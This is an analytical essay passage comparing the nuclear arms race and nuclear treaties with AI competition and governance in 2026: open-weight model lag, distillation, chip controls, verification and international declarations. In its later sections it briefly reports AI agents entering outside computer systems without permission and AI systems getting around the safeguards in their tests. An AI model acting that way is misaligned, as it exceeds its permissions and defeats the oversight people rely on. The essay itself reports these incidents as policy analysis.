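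Katja Grace examined Szilard's record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies risks from advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that he probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may not have mattered because the project was far behind for other reasons. She also found that the committee Roosevelt set up after Szilard and Einstein's letter does not appear to have caused the American programme to speed up later. Although Szilard saw the danger years before almost anyone else, he had only a modest effect on who got the bomb and when.

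### Racing a rival who had stopped

Many scientists joined the Allied programmes because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In June 1942 German leaders decided against a large programme. Their physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, and the war economy was short of labour and materials. Three months later the United States committed itself fully to the race, although Germany had already dropped out.

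The Allies repeatedly sabotaged the heavy water plant in Norway, but they did surprisingly little spying on the German programme until after the Normandy landings in 1944. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing." Ord still thinks the race was reasonable given what the Allies knew, and a German monopoly would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one justified a great deal. That argument supports starting the Allied programme better than it supports continuing for years with so little checking on the Germans.

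The United States repeated the mistake in the late 1950s. Its intelligence services expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960, and the United States hurried to build its own. A new estimate in 1961 put the number of Soviet missiles at four, when the United States had about 40.

People who want faster AI development often say that China will otherwise get ahead. The mistakes of 1942 and 1960 show that it is worth spending money to find out how close a rival is. They do not show that the warning about China is wrong, since rivals can also be closer than they look, as the Soviet Union was in 1949. Finding out is much easier in AI, because anyone can download the strongest Chinese models and test them.

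### A lead of several months

Several organisations have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this gap also roughly measures how far China trails the United States. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* lists the research group's estimates since 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested a model from the Beijing company Z.ai in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute looked at cybersecurity, as Semafor reports in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and so did Barry in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*.

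| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight models, general ability | 3 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 |
| Semafor | August 2026 | Open-weight models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
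| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

The estimates vary partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on public ones. Developers can deliberately prepare a model for a public test, or the questions can end up in its training data by accident. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a public science test, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

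For this reason, Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to describing the gap with a single number. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, puts the difference in performance at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). That figure is even harder to interpret, because two models can be within 3% of each other on an easy test and far apart on a hard one.

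All these figures compare released models. Frontier developers also have stronger unreleased models, so the real lead is longer than the table shows, and outsiders cannot tell by how much.

A six-month lead in AI can matter more than its length suggests when compared with the four-year nuclear lead, because AI changes faster than bombs did. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, a developer six months behind has a model that can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's can. If AI began to speed up its own development and the doubling time fell to two months, six months would allow three doublings. The leader's model could then handle tasks eight times as long, which could make the lead decisive.

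For now, a lead in AI mostly gives defenders time to prepare. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so a dangerous ability becomes hard to control once such a model has it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. Defenders had the months before GLM-5.3's release to prepare for this. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer take a year or less to match the best models.

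### How followers catch up

Distillation is the cheapest way to copy a rival's model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, so it benefits from the rival's expensive training without repeating it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The nearest nuclear equivalent was collecting fallout from a rival's test, from which scientists could learn what the bomb contained but not how to build the factories needed to make one.

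Distillation has a built-in delay, because nobody outside the company that developed a model can query it before its release. Distillation helps a follower stay close behind the leader but is a poor way to overtake it.

Stealing the weights would remove the delay. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. Design secrets leak as well. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology for the benefit of China.

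Knowledge also moves when people change jobs. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and other competitors, reportedly with some offers above $100 million, and California law generally lets employees leave for a rival. Governments worried about the same thing in the 1940s. *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion* reproduces Groves's recollection that the French physicist Pierre Auger had worked in the Allied laboratory in Montreal and then went home to Joliot-Curie. The British assured the Americans that Auger would correct the French only if they made serious errors. Such corrections would have helped the French a great deal, since a wrong measurement or reactor layout had delayed other programmes by years.

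### Are chips the new uranium?

Governments cannot easily stop ideas from spreading, so they try to control something physical. Girish Sastry and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, because governments can detect it, count it and deny it to people, and because very few companies can make the best chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.

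Chips are in one way a better target for controls than uranium ore was. Many countries have uranium in the ground, but chips have to be made in factories. The supply of chips is more like uranium enrichment, which also depends on a plant that is hard to build.

The comparison with uranium no longer holds once chips leave the factory, because chips are harder to detect. Uranium is radioactive, but a chip gives off nothing that identifies it, fits in a suitcase and can pass as ordinary electronics on a customs declaration. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's chips to China. A very large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity, but smaller ones are not. Foreign customers can also rent chips over the internet without importing any.

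The products differ even more. Each bomb uses up its own uranium or plutonium, so a country with material for ten bombs can build only ten. A model has to be trained only once, and its owner can then make any number of copies of the weights at almost no cost. Controls on chips can delay the first copy and limit how many people can run the model at once, but they cannot take back copies that already exist.

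The compute needed for a given level of AI also keeps falling as algorithms improve, whereas physics fixes the critical mass of uranium-235. If efficiency triples each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips could match the leader's current model in about two years. The leader would have a better model by then, so chip controls can preserve a lead even though they cannot keep any particular ability out of reach for long. The controls also need constant updating because chips, unlike enriched uranium, go out of date within a few years.

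The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, but has since partly relaxed them. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the proceeds. In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the controls were still causing difficulties, and listed them and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese developers may fall up to nine months behind. If they do, the controls and the crackdown together might add a few months to the lag, judging by what others measured earlier in the year.

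### Keeping a discovery about codes secret

AI developers now face Szilard's problem. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. They advise moving faster to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. These methods rely on different mathematics and do not have the weaknesses the researchers found.

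Secrecy has worked better here than in 1939, partly because only two companies had to agree and both wanted to. Rumours got out anyway. A week before the announcement, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) discussed speculation that AI companies were holding back dangerous results, which Cook doubted. The announcement confirmed that there was something to find. Like Hiroshima, this may encourage others to look, but the companies could hardly urge everyone to change their systems without giving a reason.

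The companies still publish some of their findings. On 30 November Anthropic released other results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the post-quantum methods. The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, explains that the new attack on certain lattices would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems now in use. Anthropic could therefore publish it safely, unlike the secret findings, which affect cryptography that people depend on today.

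Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed. She also argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she benefits if research continues, as do the two AI companies that cite her. But the nuclear record supports her on independent discovery. Three physicists thought of the chain reaction within about a week of hearing about fission, and two companies have now found weaknesses in cryptography within months of each other.

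Her argument is weaker if only the most advanced models can make such discoveries, because slower research at the leading companies would then delay everyone, including the attackers who will use open-weight models later. Slower research would also delay the warning, which matters because people can replace weak cryptography in advance, whereas scientists had no defence to install against an atomic bomb. The discovery therefore only has to stay secret until people have replaced the cryptography.

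Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems off the old methods in the first half of 2027. Open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity tests in October 2026. The lag could be longer for finding a flaw in mathematics, because that is a different task and the companies used unreleased models. If it is not much longer, people with open-weight models could find the same weaknesses during 2027, when many banks, hospitals and governments will probably still be using the old methods.

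## Does the history of nuclear agreements predict how states will govern AI?

Leads in AI do not last long, so many people want states to agree on limits before dangerous abilities spread. States tried this with nuclear energy, but their first attempt failed within a year, and the best-known agreements came 12, 18 and 23 years after Hiroshima.

### The plan to give up the bomb

American officials began considering international control before they had a working bomb. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. They suggested sharing scientific information and letting an international body carry out inspections. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain how ideas that would normally have seemed naive became official policy. The bomb frightened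 the public, the war had discredited ordinary politics, countries were already founding new institutions such as the United Nations, and the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for control.

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy. To prepare the American position, a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power agency, asked Robert Oppenheimer and other experts for a plan. The experts thought inspections alone would not work, so their March 1946 report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. States could still operate power reactors.

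The Authority would spread its plants among several countries. A government that broke the agreement by seizing the plants on its territory would gain little, because others would have similar plants on theirs. The Authority would also supply reactors with "denatured" fuel, which experts at the time wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the UN commission in June 1946, saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He had made the plan much tougher than the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council. He also wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources,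 before the United States gave up anything important.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order. Countries would destroy their atomic weapons, which only the United States had at the time, within three months of a treaty taking effect, and the veto would stay.

Each country's plan made the other take the early risk. If Baruch's plan broke down halfway, the Americans would know about Soviet resources and still have their bombs. If Gromyko's plan broke down halfway, the American bombs would be gone and the Soviet Union could continue its own programme in secret. An agreement to slow AI would raise the same problem, because either the leader would have to stop training before it could be sure its rival was complying, or the rival would have to open its data centres to inspection first.

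In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the talks continued until the Soviet test of 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The delay made disarmament much harder, because the world's arsenal grew from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

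Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had more than enough reasons to fail. The two countries mistrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 the American government had given up hope and was negotiating only for propaganda. People still disagree about Baruch's intentions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* presents his proposal as "an early, serious attempt" at control, while the historian Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, suggests that Baruch designed it as propaganda. With so many causes, nobody can tell whether a fairer plan would have succeeded. But the talks began only ten months after Hiroshima, so even a very visible catastrophe does not produce an agreement by itself.

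### Later agreements asked for less

President Eisenhower proposed an international agency in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. By then the Soviet Union had its own hydrogen bomb, so the agency could not preserve an American monopoly. Its role was to help other countries use nuclear energy and check that they did not use this help for military purposes. It required little of the superpowers, which kept their weapons and the plants that made them.

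Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the shock of Hiroshima does not by itself explain why world leaders tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several leading figures of the time believed nobody could stop it. Eisenhower's proposal also served other American aims, such as drawing attention away from bombs and shaping the new world order. Röhrlich concludes that states adopted the controls they were willing to accept rather than the most reliable ones.

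She also disputes the common claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is 4% or 60% uranium-235, but physics does not determine how much enrichment a country should be allowed. The usual boundary between low and high enrichment, 20%, is a convention, and governments have argued for decades about whether Iran may enrich uranium at all. According to Röhrlich, most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centred on such disagreements.

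Governments can therefore set a threshold for AI too. The European Union already places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Maintaining such a threshold is harder than setting it, because better algorithms will let developers train equally capable models with less compute.

Public fear played a larger part in the 1963 test ban. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and people in many countries began to worry about radioactive material in their food. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. The following July, after nearly five years of formal talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the treaty in less than two weeks.

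They managed this by leaving out underground tests, which they could not verify. Instruments could detect a test in the atmosphere from thousands of miles away, but a small underground explosion looked much like an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and both superpowers continued testing underground. France and China refused to sign.

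The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 grew out of the superpowers' shared interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and the Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep them from West Germany. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate on disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline.

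| Proposal | Years after Hiroshima | What the superpowers had to give up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | 1 | Atomic weapons and national control of dangerous plants | Failed |
| IAEA, 1957 | 12 | Very little | Still operating |
| Test ban, 1963 | 18 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | In force, without France and China |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 23 | Passing nuclear weapons to other countries | In force, with nearly every country a member |

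### Does agreement need a catastrophe and a decade?

Some people infer from this sequence that states need a visible catastrophe, a shared sense of vulnerability and more than a decade before they agree. The evidence is weakest for the need for a catastrophe. Hiroshima came before both the failure of 1946 and the later successes, and the Cuban missile crisis was a near miss. In 1967 states banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had put one there.

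Shared vulnerability fits the record better. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from limiting the spread of weapons. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union rejected the American plan as an attempt to preserve that monopoly. But the later agreements also required much less of the superpowers, so it is impossible to tell from four cases whether shared vulnerability or modest demands explain why those agreements succeeded.

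The passage of time did not itself produce the nuclear agreements. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban treaty needed less than two weeks once their governments wanted a treaty and had dropped the part they could not verify. Counting the same 12 to 23 years from the release of ChatGPT would put the first major AI agreements between 2034 and 2045, but nothing about AI makes those dates likely.

AI has caused no disaster comparable to Hiroshima, but incidents have begun to put pressure on governments. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents fuel pressure for AI regulation* (2026) describes demands for tighter rules after both companies reported that their AI agents had entered outside computer systems without permission. If a near miss was enough to bring about a nuclear agreement in 1963, a serious incident of this kind might be enough to bring about one on AI.

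The United States and China share some dangers from AI, such as attacks on their computer networks, but neither can yet use AI to destroy the other. They also have less reason to stop competing than the nuclear superpowers had. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive a surprise attack and strike back. They see no such plateau in the military value of AI, so a country that agreed to stop competing might give up far more than a nuclear superpower would have.

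Agreement is most likely on a danger from third parties, as in 1968. Neither government wants terrorists to use AI to make a biological weapon. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, starting with a ban on this use of AI (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). A 1972 treaty already bans biological weapons, but it has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it. A new promise would add little unless states could check it or also agreed to limit the models that could help terrorists. Such limits might disadvantage China more, because Chinese companies lead in open-weight models.

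### Nuclear institutions redesigned for AI

Sam Altman of OpenAI named the IAEA as a precedent for regulating AI when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. An equivalent agency for AI could set safety standards, inspect developers and do its own research. Most studies of this idea that Hatz reviewed also stress its limits, since software is harder to monitor than uranium and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. The agency can report a violation to the Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can then block a response with the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove.

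Other proposals adapt the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI, and together restrict the supply of chips to non-members. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest an "NPT+", which would let a limited number of states have advanced AI but regulate how they use it and require them to share the benefits.

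Both proposals depend on whether countries without advanced AI would consider the bargain fair. Participants at a UN-backed summit in Barbados in November 2026 asked for shared regional pools of AI chips, so there is demand for the benefits. China would be harder to persuade. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that a rival will not accept an agreement that locks in another country's lead, and China would see an American-led group that controlled the best chips in much the same way.

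Hendrycks and colleagues describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage holds rivals back. It would need no treaty and would create the shared vulnerability that AI lacks. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while a state that carried out this threat would be attacking first, against a rival that had only trained a model.

The nuclear record gives little reason to expect states to carry out such a threat against a major power. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme before 1949, and in 1963 and 1964 it considered striking China's nuclear sites but decided against it. States have mostly attacked the programmes of weaker countries, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in 2025.

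In AI Frontiers, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject nuclear agreements as a model for governing AI. They say AI has wider uses than nuclear technology and no counterpart to plutonium. They also think its strategic value is a matter of degree. A slightly weaker AI model is only slightly less useful, whereas even one crude atomic bomb changes a country's position in the world.

Horowitz and Kahn's strongest argument against a non-proliferation treaty for AI is that AI has no equivalent to "no bombs", a simple rule that covers most of what other countries fear from nuclear technology. They allow that a breakthrough to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might make such a rule possible.

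Horowitz and Kahn are less convincing when they call the nuclear system "essentially an export cartel". Japan, Sweden and West Germany could have built bombs with their own industry but joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead, which export controls alone cannot explain. Horowitz and Kahn would rather model AI governance on bodies that set common standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. That suits most commercial AI, because AI users, like airlines, want products that work safely everywhere. It is less clear why a state racing for military advantage would follow such standards.

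### Could inspectors check an agreement on AI?

In 2023 Mauricio Baker examined how states had verified three kinds of nuclear arms agreement. He concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI agreement need not be harder than the verification problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. His argument concerns AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips, because inspectors can count chips and visit data centres. They would also need a way to check what the chips had computed without learning a company's or country's secrets. Baker wanted states to start an inspection system early, even if it was incomplete, so that they could close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

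Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose a country secretly uses 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden training run, and inspectors can tell from a chip's records whether it was used in that run. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of not having been used, so the chance of missing the violation after 300 checks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Random checks cannot find chips that a country never declared. The IAEA had a similar problem in Iraq, where inspectors discovered a large secret enrichment programme after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the agency introduced stronger inspections that let it look beyond declared sites. Although it took a war to expose the gap, this supports Baker's idea that an incomplete system can improve.

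The test ban also supports early preparation. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because negotiators could not reliably tell explosions from earthquakes. The United States had begun funding research on the problem a few years earlier, and today a worldwide network of instruments can detect quite small underground tests.

In 2025 Baker and four colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes that encourage whistleblowers. Combining methods helps even if each is unreliable. If each of the six missed half of all violations and their failures were unrelated, only about 1.6% of violations would escape all six. But much of the technology still needs research.

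Two studies in Hatz's review also identify political obstacles. Hickey draws on the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles, and argues that inspectors need clear ways to distinguish permitted AI systems from forbidden ones. Ding found that countries could share complicated nuclear safety technology only if they trusted each other, because each risked revealing secrets. None of these verification methods would catch someone misusing an open-weight model on a few chips at home, so they are far better suited to checking limits on the largest projects than a ban on biological misuse.

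### What governments agreed in late 2026

In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and perhaps an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites recent cases in which AI systems got around the safeguards in their tests. So incidents short of a catastrophe have already prompted some governments to act.

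President Trump, by contrast, told the UN that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). At the Security Council the same week, China called for shared global governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). China is behind in AI, so limits on the leading country would suit it, as they suited the Soviet Union in 1946. Its support is therefore weak evidence of which limits it would accept on itself. Trump did have AI executives sign an agreement in September, but The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes it as mainly self-regulation.

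On 9 November France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the first states to sign. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Companies that signed include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

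Developers who signed the declaration promise to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting down the models they control, even during training. They will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them a lot of discretion. The signatories also promise to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. But the declaration is a political statement with no legal force. It sets no common limits on risk, no deadlines and no penalties, and it creates no body to check whether signatories keep their promises. The word "verification" appears in the list of urgent priorities in the French and Dutch copies but not in the Canadian one.

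Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A year is enough time to write such a framework, since its drafters can draw on the IAEA and other existing models, but it is probably not enough to win over the United States.

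Guterres had already warned in September that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The nuclear record supports him. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union started again in September 1961. OpenAI and Anthropic could end the pauses they chose in 2026 just as easily.

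Britain wants an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", when it leads the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims: people can control AI, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check developers' work, and AI serves the public good. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan on 30 November, days after an attack on a British ministry that he suspects AI tools made possible. At the same time, the country's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). Britain will seek the agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement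 on AI regulation* (2026).

The Compact is still only a proposal, and G20 declarations are not legally binding. Its advantage over the Paris Call is that the United States and China both belong to the G20. Because the group works by consensus, either could block the Compact or insist on a weaker text. If the nuclear record is a guide, they are most likely to accept an agreement that requires little of them, as the superpowers did with the IAEA. Such an agreement could become useful later, but the IAEA took 40 years to get its stronger inspections, and AI is changing far too quickly for a delay that long.
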